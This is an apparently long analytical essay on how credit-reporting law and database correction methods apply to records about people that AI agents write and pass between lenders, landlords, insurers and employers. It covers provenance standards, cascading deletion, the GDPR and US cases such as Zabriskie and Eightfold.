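The first premise is true of Elizabeth's late payment, since only her bank can trace the money. But the furnisher is not always in the best position. A bureau can more easily avoid mixing up two people called Elizabeth Garcia. The collector in Ward's case was not there when his daughter applied for the flat and had little to go on beyond the application. Elizabeth may also be the first to notice a false late payment. The premise therefore supports holding furnishers liable for mistakes in their own books, especially after someone has pointed them out.

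Banks gain from reporting, so it seems fair that they bear some of the costs. But rival lenders and reliable borrowers gain too, and reporting is voluntary. A bank that paid for all the harm its errors caused but received only part of the benefit might report less than would be best for everyone, for example by leaving out details such as credit limits.

Elizabeth pays the higher mortgage rate to another lender, so her bank may not notice the harm. The bank does have a real incentive to avoid errors, because an angry customer might leave. A debt collector has hardly any such incentive, because the people in its files never chose it and can't leave. The bank also buys reports from the same pool of data it added the error to, but that is a weak incentive for any furnisher that supplies only a small part of the pool.

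The fourth premise needs the most care, because a furnisher can reduce its liability without making its records more accurate. Suppose 30% of the disputes a bank receives concern real errors, and a successful lawsuit costs it $10,000 on average. Investigating a dispute costs $20 and catches nine in ten real errors. Deleting the record without checking costs the bank $25 in lost leverage over borrowers who owe money. The table shows the bank's expected cost per dispute if it has to pay for every false record that leads to a successful claim.

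| Chance that a person with a real error sues and wins | Confirm without checking | Investigate | Delete without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $15 | $21.50 | $25 |
| 1% | $30 | $23 | $25 |
| 2% | $60 | $26 | $25 |

When lawsuits are rare, the cheapest response for the bank is to confirm every disputed record. At a lawsuit rate of 1%, investigating is cheapest. At 2%, deleting every disputed record is cheapest, although 70% of them are true. Lenders would then miss real defaults and would probably charge reliable borrowers more to cover the losses.

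The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that the Act punishes unreasonable investigations and not all errors. If the bank is not liable for errors that a careful investigation misses, investigating costs it $20 in every row and stays cheaper than deletion however likely a lawsuit becomes. This works only if courts can recognise a careful investigation and the bank trusts that they will. A ruling that makes it harder for people to win a lawsuit can also move the bank from the second row to the first, where it stops checking.

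There is little direct evidence on how furnishers respond to liability. Deletion is a real risk, since Turner and colleagues found that some furnishers change whatever a customer disputes. Duties as modest as the present ones seem less likely than feared to make furnishers stop reporting altogether, since thousands were still reporting every month some 15 years after those duties took effect. But nobody knows how many more would have reported without the duties, and much heavier liability could have a different effect.

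There is also no good measure of accuracy from before the duties existed, so the FTC's 2012 study can't show whether the duties helped. ProPublica's comparison of relief rates suggests that a binding order may make a bureau more responsive, but it covers only three bureaus and no furnishers. Researchers could use the Ward ruling to learn more. They could take random samples of disputes from before and after July 2026, both in Tenth Circuit states and in states where the law did not change, and have independent reviewers decide which records were wrong. If furnishers began to confirm more false records only in the Tenth Circuit, that would be good evidence that they respond to the threat of lawsuits.

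### When an agent writes the record

The agent that counted Elizabeth's car loan twice and put "multiple delinquencies" in the shared store has no money and can't be sued, so one of the companies behind it has to be liable for the record. That could be the lender that deployed the agent, the developer of the model, or the platform that runs the store.

| Company | What it can do cheaply | What it can't easily do |
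|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Compare the summary with the credit report | Repair the model |
| Model developer | Reduce double counting for all its customers | See Elizabeth's file |
| Platform | Log who wrote and read the entry, and forward disputes | Find out how many loans she has |

The deployer fits the furnisher's role best. It holds the credit report, chose to let an agent write to the store, and benefits from the store's records. It should be liable to Elizabeth even if the model was at fault, because she can't tell whether the model, the lender's instructions or a badly scanned document caused the error. But if the same fault affects thousands of deployers, the developer can fix it far more cheaply than they can, so the developer should bear some of the cost.

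The platform most resembles a bureau, but the Act may let it avoid a bureau's duties. If the platform doesn't legally count as a bureau, a dispute sent to it doesn't trigger the lender's duty to investigate, the only furnisher duty Elizabeth could enforce. She would be in the same position as if she had written only to her bank. But the Act's bar on defamation and negligence suits might not apply either, in which case she could try an ordinary defamation suit. Many states, though, protect businesses that share information in good faith with others who have a legitimate interest in it.

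Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Elizabeth still has to show that the lender owed her a duty, broke it and caused her loss. The lender can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company was at fault. AB 316 also can't override the federal bar on negligence suits where that applies.

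The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. However, the directive compensates people only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or to data that they don't use professionally. A higher interest rate or a refused loan is a purely economic loss, which does not count by itself, so Elizabeth probably would not have a claim. A patient could have one if an agent mixed up her records with another patient's and a hospital gave her a drug she was allergic to.

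A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. This could have helped someone who knew that a chain of agents had produced a false record but couldn't tell where the error had occurred. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

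Elizabeth's best claim in the EU is therefore under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by violations. If several companies are responsible for the same harm, each can be liable to her for all of it and then recover a share from the others. This helps when an error has passed through a chain of agents, because she doesn't have to work out each company's share before she gets paid.

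Contracts between the companies usually determine who ends up paying. Suppose the lender pays the model developer $200,000 a year under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The double counting affects 5,000 applicants, and each wins $1,000 from the lender. The lender owes $5 million and can recover at most $200,000, or 4%, from the developer. The developer then has little financial reason to fix the fault, apart from the risk of losing customers. If the lender goes bankrupt, the applicants may get nothing. The cap does not bind them, but they may have no claim of their own against the developer.

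A higher liability cap for errors in records about people would give the developer more reason to act, and required insurance would protect applicants if the lender failed. Companies that share a store could also agree to investigate disputes by a deadline, whether or not the law treats the platform as a bureau. The most useful term for Elizabeth would let record subjects enforce that promise themselves. Without it, only the other companies can sue when a lender ignores her dispute, and they have little to gain by suing.

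## How to trace a record and correct every copy

Suppose Elizabeth moves out of a rented flat on 31 March. Nobody tells her landlord's AI billing agent that her lease has ended, so it charges her $1,800 for April and, when she doesn't pay, records a rent debt. A tenant-screening firm copies the debt into her file. When she applies for a credit card, the bank's agent buys the firm's report, writes "recent housing debt" in a summary and gives her a limit of $500. The bank also arranges insurance, so it sends the summary to an insurer, which raises her premium. An employer buys its own report from the screening firm and withdraws a job offer.

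In June, Elizabeth shows the landlord her lease, and the landlord agrees that she owes nothing. Four other institutions still hold the debt or something based on it, and the landlord has dealt only with the screening firm. To find the others, someone needs the record's provenance, which is information about where it came from, who changed it and what others derived from it.

### What provenance can and can't show

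Provenance connects the steps a record goes through at different institutions, though people sometimes confuse it with a digital signature or an audit log. If the landlord's agent signs the debt record, the screening firm can check that it came from the landlord and that nobody altered it on the way. But the signature doesn't show which bill the agent relied on. The bank's audit log lists what the bank's own software did, such as opening a report and writing a summary a minute later. The insurer keeps a separate log, perhaps with a different identifier for the same debt.

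None of these shows that a record is true. A complete and accurate history of the rent debt would lead back to the April bill, but the bill would still be wrong. The history helps because it narrows the question from whether Elizabeth owes rent to why the agent billed her for April, which anyone with the lease can answer.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, gives institutions a common way to describe such histories in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as the April bill or the bank's summary. An activity, such as the landlord's billing run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term covers more than AI agents.

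The standard names the links between the parts. The billing run *used* a list of tenants and *generated* the bill, the bank's summary *was derived from* the screening report, and the bank's software *acted on behalf of* the bank. The last link, as the standard defines it, leaves the bank with some responsibility for what its software does.

The companion guide, W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), follows a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She traces the chart to a set of regional totals, and the totals to a government dataset. She finds that Derek, who works for a chart company, produced both the totals and the chart. The newspaper, the chart company and the government each wrote part of this record, and the parts fit together because they use the same kinds of link. Betty still has to compare the dataset with the chart to learn whether Derek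 made a mistake.

The standard treats each revision of a record as a new entity. If the landlord overwrites $1,800 with $0, a bank employee who follows the link from the screening report will find a debt of zero and won't know why the report shows a different amount. If the landlord keeps both versions, the employee can see that the screening firm copied the first one and that the landlord has since replaced it.

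Records of what AI agents do need some extra detail. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend the standard to cover the tools an agent runs, the AI models those tools call, and each prompt and response. They built it for work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers are developing a system that prints metal parts layer by layer. An AI agent picks the settings for the next layer from several scored options. Each choice informs the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the part.

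With the full history in one database, a researcher can start from a faulty decision and search backwards for its cause, or forwards for everything it affected. In the same way, the bank could search backwards from "recent housing debt" to find the screening report, and forwards to find the $500 limit and the insurer.

In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues demonstrated the searches on a workflow that mimics the printing system, but did not measure how often the searches find the right cause. A single laboratory controlled that workflow, whereas Elizabeth's debt passed through five institutions. The software captures only the tools and model calls that developers have connected to it, so one unconnected step can break the trail.

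### What each shared record should carry

To correct a rent debt record, institutions need a permanent identifier for it and seven other fields, but not a full history of every prompt.

| Field | Entry for the rent debt | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The landlord, through its billing agent | Sending a dispute to the right place |
| Time | Rent due 1 April, debt recorded 5 May | Spotting outdated records |
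| Evidence | April bill and lease | Checking the claim itself |
| Method | Billing agent, version 3.2, compared bills with payments | Finding other records with the same fault |
| Parent records | April bill, tenant list of 28 March | Tracing causes and copies |
| Dispute status | Disputed 9 June | Warning anyone about to rely on it |
| Expiry | Check again by 3 August | Limiting how long a missed error lasts |

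The evidence field might have prevented this error, since the lease ends the day before the rent is supposedly due. The method field matters most to other tenants. If version 3.2 billed Elizabeth after she left, the landlord should search for everyone else who moved out while that version was running.

Each copy of a record has to include a link where its holder can look up the current dispute status, because a copy can't show a dispute filed after it was made. The copy the employer bought on 20 May, for example, will never show the dispute Elizabeth filed on 9 June.

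### Withdrawing a record and what depends on it

Computer scientists were working on this problem decades before AI agents exchanged records. In 1979, Doyle developed a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for its conclusions. When someone changes a starting fact, the program uses those reasons to find the affected conclusions. Doyle also called it a reason maintenance system, which is a better name because the program tracks how it reached its conclusions but can't check whether the starting facts are true.

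Databases have a similar method called delete and rederive. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes how the database first deletes more than it needs to, then restores whatever the remaining facts still support.

Correcting a record about a person takes a few more steps. The landlord marks the debt as withdrawn. Each holder of the record then finds and suspends everything that depends on the debt, recomputes what it can, and restores anything with independent support. It also notifies everyone it sent the record to, reopens the decisions that relied on the debt, and blocks the debt from being added again.

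| Holder | Record or decision | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Rent debt of $1,800 | April bill | Withdrawn |
| Screening firm | Copy of the debt | Landlord's record | Deleted |
| Bank | "Recent housing debt" | Screening report | Deleted |
| Bank | Flag for extra identity checks | Housing debt or a recent move | Kept |
| Bank | $500 credit limit | Bank's summary | Recomputed |
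| Insurer | Premium raised by $15 a month | Bank's summary | Recomputed, with a refund |
| Employer | Withdrawn job offer | Screening report | Reopened |

The bank keeps the flag for identity checks because Elizabeth did move recently, and its policy requires the checks after any move. Without the restoring step, the bank would delete a flag it still has good reason to keep.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which the database counts how many ways it can derive each fact and deletes the fact when the count reaches zero. This works for the flag, whose count falls from two to one. But it fails when records support each other in a circle. Suppose the screening firm also collects data from the bank, so that its file on Elizabeth cites both the landlord and the bank's summary, while the summary cites the firm's file. When the landlord withdraws the debt, the file's count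 falls from two to one and the summary's stays at one. Neither reaches zero, so both records survive, although nothing outside the circle supports them. Delete and rederive would remove both and restore neither, because neither can be derived from the records that remain.

The standard method deletes many facts unnecessarily and then has to restore them. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) gives an example with five facts linked by a rule. When someone withdraws one fact, the standard method deletes four and then restores three. The paper's improved version deletes only two and restores one, because it keeps a separate count of the support that can't be circular. In a test with three million facts, deleting 1,000 took the standard method 28 minutes on average and the improved version about 10 seconds.

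Deletion is often much slower than addition in practice, according to *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023). When Hu and colleagues deleted 68% of the facts in a biological database, the standard method took about 105 minutes, while rebuilding everything from the remaining facts took 31 seconds. If a faulty agent has contaminated most of a shared store, the store's operator should consider rebuilding it from the original documents.

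These timings come from databases that apply fixed logical rules. An AI agent that rewrites a summary may produce a different one each time and make a new mistake, so the bank should check the new summary against the report before restoring the decisions that rely on it.

Suspending too much can also hurt people. Suppose the bank used the landlord's file to confirm that Elizabeth had rented the flat for three years. If it suspends that confirmation along with the debt, her next application could stall for lack of a rental history. Hu and colleagues describe an alternative that looks for other support first and deletes a fact only if it finds none. Holders could do this for records that help the person and suspend harmful ones immediately. In either case, a holder has to act on the errors it finds, since detecting errors without blocking them achieved almost nothing in tests by Xie and colleagues.

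Database methods don't reopen decisions based on the error. The insurer can recompute the premium and refund $15 for each month Elizabeth overpaid, but the employer may have given the job to someone else. The employer could still consider her for the next vacancy and remove the withdrawn offer from any record it shares.

### The odds of reaching every holder

If each of the five holders independently has a 90% chance of applying the correction, the chance that all five apply it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one holder keeps the false debt. If 20 institutions held it, the chance that all of them would apply the correction would be 12%.

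The number of copies left uncorrected also depends on who notifies whom. If the landlord could notify all five holders directly, an average of 0.5 copies would remain uncorrected. But the landlord knows only the screening firm, so the notice has to follow the path the debt took. If each holder passes the notice on only after applying the correction, it reaches the insurer only if the landlord, the screening firm and the bank have all applied it and passed it on. The chance that all five apply the correction is still 59%, but the average number of uncorrected copies rises to about 1.2, because one failure now keeps the notice from reaching anyone further along the path.

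If every sender asks for an acknowledgement and tries again when none arrives, and the second attempt also works nine times in ten, the chance of correcting all five rises to 95%. This assumes that the second failure is independent of the first. It won't be if the insurer's software can't match the notice to Elizabeth's file, because the same notice will fail every time until a person looks at it.

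One uncorrected copy can undo the other corrections. Suppose the insurer keeps the debt in its records and sends its customer data to the screening firm each month, and the firm's block on re-adding removed records fails 5% of the time. The debt then has a 46% chance of returning to the firm's file within a year, and the firm might sell the record to the bank and the employer again.

To prevent this, the firm has to keep a trace of what it deleted. A trace that matches only the exact wording or the creditor's name is too weak, as Equifax's reinsertion failures showed. The firm would be safer blocking any record whose parents include the withdrawn debt, whatever name it arrives under. If a record lists no parents but matches the debt's tenancy, month and amount, the firm should hold it until somebody checks it. But it shouldn't block every future rent debt in Elizabeth's name, because she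 might really owe one someday.

### Notices, status checks and expiry dates

Sending notices puts the work on whoever corrects the record. Recipients could instead check the record's status each time they use it. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) sets out a web standard for doing this with verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a recipient can verify.

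The issuer gives each credential a position in a string of ones and zeros. A zero means the credential is still in force, and a one means the issuer has withdrawn it. The recipient downloads the whole string and looks up the credential's position. The string has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes and usually compress to a few hundred bytes when the issuer has withdrawn few credentials.

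The standard distinguishes suspension, which the issuer can reverse, from revocation, which it can't. The landlord could suspend the record of the rent debt when Elizabeth disputes it and revoke the record once she proves her case. If the landlord revoked it by mistake, it would have to issue a new one. Issuers can also use a status to show that an updated version is available, or define their own messages, such as "under review". They must choose the possible messages when they issue the record, so a landlord that wants to be able to mark a debt as disputed must include that message from the start.

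A bank that checks whether a debt record has been revoked learns only whether the landlord has withdrawn it, not whether it is correct. The record may be wrong even if the landlord never revoked it. A revoked record may also be true. For example, a university might revoke a degree certificate because someone stole the university's signing key, although the graduate still has the degree.

An expiry date works without any contact between institutions. If the bank has to discard or renew its copy every 90 days, an error lasts at most 90 days after a missed correction, or about 45 on average if corrections are issued at random points in the cycle. But true records expire too, and renewing them costs money. Everything based on the record also has to keep the record's expiry date. If the bank's agent gives each new summary a fresh 90 days, it can keep the debt on file forever by summarising its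 own summaries.

| Method | Works well when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | The sender knows every recipient, and decisions need reopening | A recipient is unknown or ignores the notice |
| Status checks | Recipients look up the record before each use | A summary has lost the identifier, or nobody looks |
| Expiry dates | The source or the recipient can't be reached | The harm happens before the date |

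Institutions should combine notices with status checks. A status check that catches nine in ten of the errors missed by notices would raise the chance of containing the debt at all five holders from 59% to 95%, the same gain as sending each notice twice. The check would also work if the landlord didn't know the insurer existed. But a check before each use can't help with a decision already made. The employer looked at the report in May, withdrew the offer and has no reason to look again. It could keep the identifiers of the records it relied on for each refusal and check them monthly for, say, two years. It would then learn that a record had been withdrawn even if no notice reached it.

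### What the law requires

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau or screening firm that deletes a record after a dispute must notify past recipients of the report, but only if the person asks and names them (*Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, govinfo). The rule covers recipients who got the report within the past two years for employment, or within the past six months for any other purpose. The company must tell the person about this right when it sends the result of the dispute.

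If Elizabeth asks in June, the screening firm must notify the bank and the employer, which bought their reports in May. If she doesn't learn of the debt until December, the six-month limit for notifying the bank will have passed. The firm must disclose the bank's purchase to her for at least a year, so she could still see the bank on the list but have no right to make the firm contact it. The firm never has to notify the insurer, because the insurer got the debt from the bank. The section also doesn't require recipients to act on a notice.

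The rules on reinsertion are stronger. Besides getting the furnisher's certification and notifying Elizabeth, the firm must have reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing. Its notice must name the furnisher involved and tell her that she can add a statement disputing the record. The law therefore already guarantees her a little information about the record's provenance. She would know which institution sent the debt back, and so whose copy to dispute next.

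Certification may mean little if an agent does it. A person signing a form for each record might check some of them, but an agent can certify 10,000 in a minute by reading the same faulty database they came from. Shared stores should therefore also require the evidence, which for a rent debt means the lease and the bill.

In Europe, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an institution that corrects or erases personal data to notify each recipient to whom it disclosed the data. Elizabeth doesn't have to request these notices, and there is no six-month limit. If she asks who the recipients are, the institution must tell her, so she can trace the record herself.

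An institution doesn't have to notify a recipient if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This exception could reward poor record-keeping, since an institution that never logged where its agents sent data may find it very hard to notify anyone. Regulators could reasonably refuse to apply the exception when the institution caused the difficulty itself.

The duty also applies one step at a time. The landlord tells the screening firm, and the firm has to tell the bank and the employer once it has corrected its own copy. If the firm refuses, Article 19 doesn't require it to pass anything on, and Elizabeth would have to get the list of recipients and contact them herself. Like the American rule, the article requires a notice about the data but not a review of the decision.

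### Summaries that lose their sources

The methods so far assume that each record lists its parents, but an agent's summary may not. The bank's agent might read 40 records about Elizabeth and write three sentences, in which only the phrase "recent housing debt" comes from the rent record. The agent used all 40 records, but under W3C's data model, using something in an activity doesn't mean the result derives from it.

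If the bank lists all 40 records as parents, it will suspend the summary too often. If sources withdraw 0.5% of records each month, a summary with 40 parents has an 18% chance of being suspended in any given month. If the summary depends on only three of those records, the chance should be 1.5%. But if the bank lets the agent choose which parents to list, the agent may leave out a record the summary depends on.

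The bank can reduce this problem by storing each claim separately with its own parents. Xie and colleagues' filter does this for messages between agents by keeping a graph of claims with their sources and times, and it marks which claims the system has confirmed. Agents may see unconfirmed claims, but the filter labels them as uncertain and doesn't count them as trusted. Xie and colleagues also propose replaying old logs to build such a graph for systems that never had one. The bank could use this method to look for claims based on the rent debt, if it kept the messages.

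A rebuilt graph will contain some wrong links, because software infers from the wording which claim came from which. For important decisions, the bank should also use the rerun test for uncited notes, and treat the rent debt as a parent of the low credit limit if the limit usually disappears in reruns without the debt.

An agent's memory needs the same treatment. The bank's agent may have saved a private note, "check housing history carefully", after reading the report. The note doesn't mention Elizabeth's debt, so a search for "$1,800" would miss the note. If the agent has to attach to each note the identifiers of the records it was reading, the bank can find this note when the landlord withdraws the debt.

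Adding a correction beneath the old note may not be enough. In the memory experiments by Yu and colleagues, more than a quarter of agents still accepted a false claim after receiving a correction. The bank should replace the note and keep the old version in an archive open to auditors but not to agents. Even a correct entry such as "rent debt withdrawn in June" could bias an agent against her. The block against reinsertion should therefore use identifiers that software can match, without showing decision-making agents a readable account of the debt.

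Backups and search indexes can also bring back a withdrawn record. If the bank restores last month's backup after a system failure, the false debt returns. The bank has to keep its list of withdrawn records separate from its backups and apply the list before any agent uses the restored data.

### When a model has learned the record

Suppose the bank also trained an AI model on its customer files before anyone corrected the debt. Training adjusted millions or billions of numbers, called weights, in response to all the files together, so the model has no row for Elizabeth that the bank could delete.

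The model might have memorised the debt and repeat it when somebody asks about Elizabeth. More likely, one false debt among millions of records changes the model very little, but a systematic fault changes it more. If the billing agent charged 3,000 former tenants for a month after they left, the model may have learned that people who have just moved don't pay their rent. Removing Elizabeth's record would do almost nothing about that, so the bank would have to correct all 3,000 records.

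The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the false records, which is expensive for a large model. The bank could prepare for this by dividing its data among, say, 20 smaller models and combining their predictions. To remove one record, it would retrain only the model trained on that record, using 5% of the data. But the saving shrinks quickly when corrections arrive in batches. Twenty withdrawn records spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 models.

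Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data by adjusting a model's weights, without retraining it from scratch. It is hard to tell whether they have worked. A model that doesn't mention the debt when the bank asks about it directly may still reveal it when the question is worded differently, or after further training. A better test compares how the adjusted model and one trained without the record treat applicants. But if the bank can afford to train the second model, it can use that model instead of the adjusted one.

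It is much safer to keep records about individuals out of a model's training data and let the model look them up in a database. A bank can then correct the database, and the model will read the new version next time. If a model has already learned false records, a filter on its output can stop it from repeating them but won't remove their influence on its decisions. For lending or hiring, the deployer should therefore retrain the model or stop using it.

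The bank needs a provenance list of which records went into which model to tell whether the rent debt affected its credit model and which models need attention. It is unclear whether a company that licenses a trained model to others has "disclosed" the records inside it, and so whether Article 19 requires it to notify those customers of a correction.

### The privacy cost of tracing

A complete trail of Elizabeth's rent debt would show that she applied for a credit card, bought insurance and looked for a job. Her former landlord should not know any of this, but will find out if every holder reports back to the landlord that it has corrected its copy.

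A record's history can be more sensitive than the record itself. PROV-AGENT stores prompts and responses in full, which makes sense for a metal printer, but in a bank a prompt might contain Elizabeth's income, her address and the names of her dependants. A database meant to help correct one false statement would then hold a second copy of everything the agent had read about her, and that copy could also contain errors or be stolen.

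Each institution could record only who sent it the debt record and who it passed the record to. The landlord would know about the screening firm but not the employer, and a correction could still pass from one institution to the next. This protects Elizabeth's privacy but makes the correction less reliable, because if one institution fails to pass it on, no later holder receives it. An independent body could keep the full list of recipients and use it only to send corrections, but the list would attract hackers and anyone curious about where people had applied for jobs.

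Status lists avoid some of this because a recipient downloads the whole list, so the landlord can't tell which record the recipient wanted to check. Longley and colleagues designed the lists this way partly so that the issuer of a driving licence wouldn't learn when somebody used it to enter a bar. The protection is weaker for a landlord with only 200 tenants, since any download must concern one of them. But the standard allows a different organisation to publish the list, so many small landlords could share one.

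Keeping status checks private conflicts with the duty to send notices, because if the landlord doesn't know who relied on the debt, it can't tell them that the debt was false. The best compromise is for recipients to log their own decisions and check the lists regularly. The employer can then discover the withdrawal without the landlord learning that Elizabeth applied for a job. The employer needs to keep only the record's identifier, the date and the decision, and can delete all three when it is too late to reopen the case.

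## How far credit reporting is a model for networks of AI agents

American credit reporting has decades of disputes, audits and lawsuits to learn from, while networks of AI agents have almost none. The case for applying the lessons of one to the other is an argument by analogy with four premises:

1. AI agents pass on records about people, as furnishers do.
2. The people concerned can't see the network or leave it.
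3. Credit reporting fails people because institutions defer to a record's source, reduce disputes to thin messages and have weak incentives to fix errors. Agent networks share these features.
4. Remedies that work in credit reporting would also work in agent networks.

The analogy is better at predicting what will go wrong than at showing how to fix it.

### Agents as furnishers

An agent that writes to a shared store acts much like a furnisher. But a bank usually reports what happened in its own accounts, while an agent often repeats what it read elsewhere or adds an inference. If Elizabeth disputes the mortgage lender's entry about her late payment, the lender has only a copy to check. A duty to investigate won't help her much unless it requires the lender to check with the bank.

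Many agents never share records about people. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists managing calendars and deploying software among the uses that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might study. Rules borrowed from credit reporting should therefore apply when institutions use a record to make decisions about someone, whether or not an agent wrote it.

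People can't withdraw from credit reporting, but they can see their files. In an agent network, Elizabeth could in theory avoid lenders that use the shared store, but only if she knew which ones did. If she runs an agent herself, she can read its memory and switch it off, but she still can't delete what it has already sent to a lender's agent.

### Do agent networks share the causes of failure?

Like credit bureaus, AI agents in a network tend to defer to whoever supplied the information. Credit bureaus accepted most furnishers' replies without review, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that checked another's factual claim against its source. The incentives are similar too. If a lender's agent writes a false entry and another lender asks Elizabeth for a larger deposit because of it, the first lender loses nothing.

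Thin messages are easier to avoid, because an agent can send Elizabeth's whole letter with her bank statement and ask follow-up questions. But richer messages alone probably won't fix the problem. The bureaus' dispute form can now carry attachments, yet Equifax's staff did not look at most of the documents people uploaded. If the narrow form had been the main cause of bad investigations, attachments should have helped more. Weak incentives seem to matter more, and they could lead an agent network to ignore long disputes as easily as short ones.

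### Where the old remedies don't fit

In credit reporting, Elizabeth knows where to start because three national bureaus hold most of the records. An agent network may have no equivalent. If 40 lenders' agents exchange records directly, she may have to ask all 40 what they hold, and any of 780 pairs of lenders could have shared something about her. The lenders could set up a joint office to receive and forward disputes, but no one is required to do so.

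Records may also be harder to check when they are opinions, such as the note that Elizabeth "may be unreliable". Institutions could let their agents share only facts that somebody can verify. They would lose some useful warnings, such as an agent's suspicion that an applicant forged her payslips, but they could instead share the reason for the suspicion, such as "the two payslips give different addresses for the same employer", which the applicant can answer.

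Credit reporting's deadlines are too long for agent networks, because agents can copy a new entry within seconds. If other agents read an entry about Elizabeth six times a day, they will read it 180 times during a 30-day investigation. An agent network therefore needs a much shorter deadline for marking an entry as disputed, perhaps a minute, even if the investigation takes longer. A lender that sees the mark should ask for other evidence before relying on the entry. The entry should stay visible, because otherwise people could use baseless disputes to conceal real debts.

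### If investigation becomes cheap

Credit reporting's rules developed when any real investigation required a person. Suppose a person earning $40 an hour takes half an hour to read the documents and trace a payment, which costs $20 per dispute. Suppose also that an agent does the same work for 50 cents and passes the hardest tenth of disputes to a person. The average cost would then be $2.50 per dispute, and the total for the 765,000 disputes a month that Equifax was handling would fall from $15.3 million to about $1.9 million.

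The costs per dispute are invented, but a fall close to this size would weaken the case for copying the old system's limits. For example, several courts hold furnishers liable only for errors they could "objectively and readily" verify. An agent that can compare a lease with a bill in a minute makes many more errors readily verifiable, so courts should expect more of institutions that use one.

However, an agent that can read documents easily still needs access to the evidence. The lender's agent can't trace Elizabeth's payment unless her bank answers its questions. The investigating agent should also work from the original documents and preferably use a different model, so that it doesn't miss the same things as the first agent. A person should be able to overrule it.

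### When a firm becomes a consumer reporting agency

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may already cover some agent networks, because it applies to any "consumer reporting agency", not just the three national bureaus. A firm qualifies if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply consumer reports to third parties. It must do so for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative.

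A consumer report is a communication from such an agency about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. It counts as a consumer report only if the information is collected, used or expected to be used to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the Act lists.

The operator of the shared store probably qualifies if it charges lenders a fee, combines their entries about each applicant and expects them to consult the result before lending. An operator that only hosts one lender's private database probably doesn't.

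There is also an exception for a report that contains only the reporting firm's own "transactions or experiences" with the person, as Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) notes. The exception covers a lender's statement that it declined Elizabeth's application, but not its statement that she has delinquencies at other banks.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a company that only supplies the software. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, licenses a program called Desktop Underwriter that helps lenders find out whether Fannie Mae will buy a loan. Some borrowers had previously sold homes through short sales, in which the lender agrees to let the owner sell for less than the mortgage debt. They alleged that the program had mistaken these sales for foreclosures and that lenders had turned them down as a result, according to Hudson Cook's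 *Ninth Circuit Rules Fannie Mae Not Consumer Reporting Agency Under FCRA* (2019).

In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, the trial court held that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency because its software evaluated credit information. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2019, with one judge dissenting. It held that even if Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated the information, its purpose was not to furnish consumer reports.

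The alleged error closely resembles one an AI agent could make by misreading a correct credit file. The borrower may find nothing wrong in her file and never see the software's findings. Another borrower, James Banneck, claimed that Fannie Mae had forbidden lenders to give people a copy of those findings. A California federal court followed the Zabriskie ruling in its *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment*, so his case ended without a trial.

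### The Eightfold case

A lawsuit about hiring software may show whether the same reasoning protects companies that sell AI assessments of people. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

Their complaint, *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from employers and online sources, including social media profiles, then scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers often discard the lowest-ranked applications before a person reads them, and that applicants have no chance to see or correct the data. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software labels people with terms like "team player"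 or "introvert".

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information provided by applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Much therefore depends on where the data came from. The software looks like an office tool if it only reads the application that Kistler sent to an employer, but the service looks more like a background check if Eightfold adds information that neither she nor the employer supplied.

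*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (Polenberg, 2026) argues that the law should regulate whoever operates the reporting function rather than whoever builds the tool. Polenberg wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else and who controlled the system. These questions are useful for agent networks, where a developer may not know what a customer's agent writes about people.

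Polenberg also points out that AI tools produce an output only when someone activates them. But a credit bureau that assembles a report only when a lender asks for one is still a consumer reporting agency. His comparison with database software is persuasive for a company that stores an employer's own files, but less so for one that adds outside data and judges the applicant.

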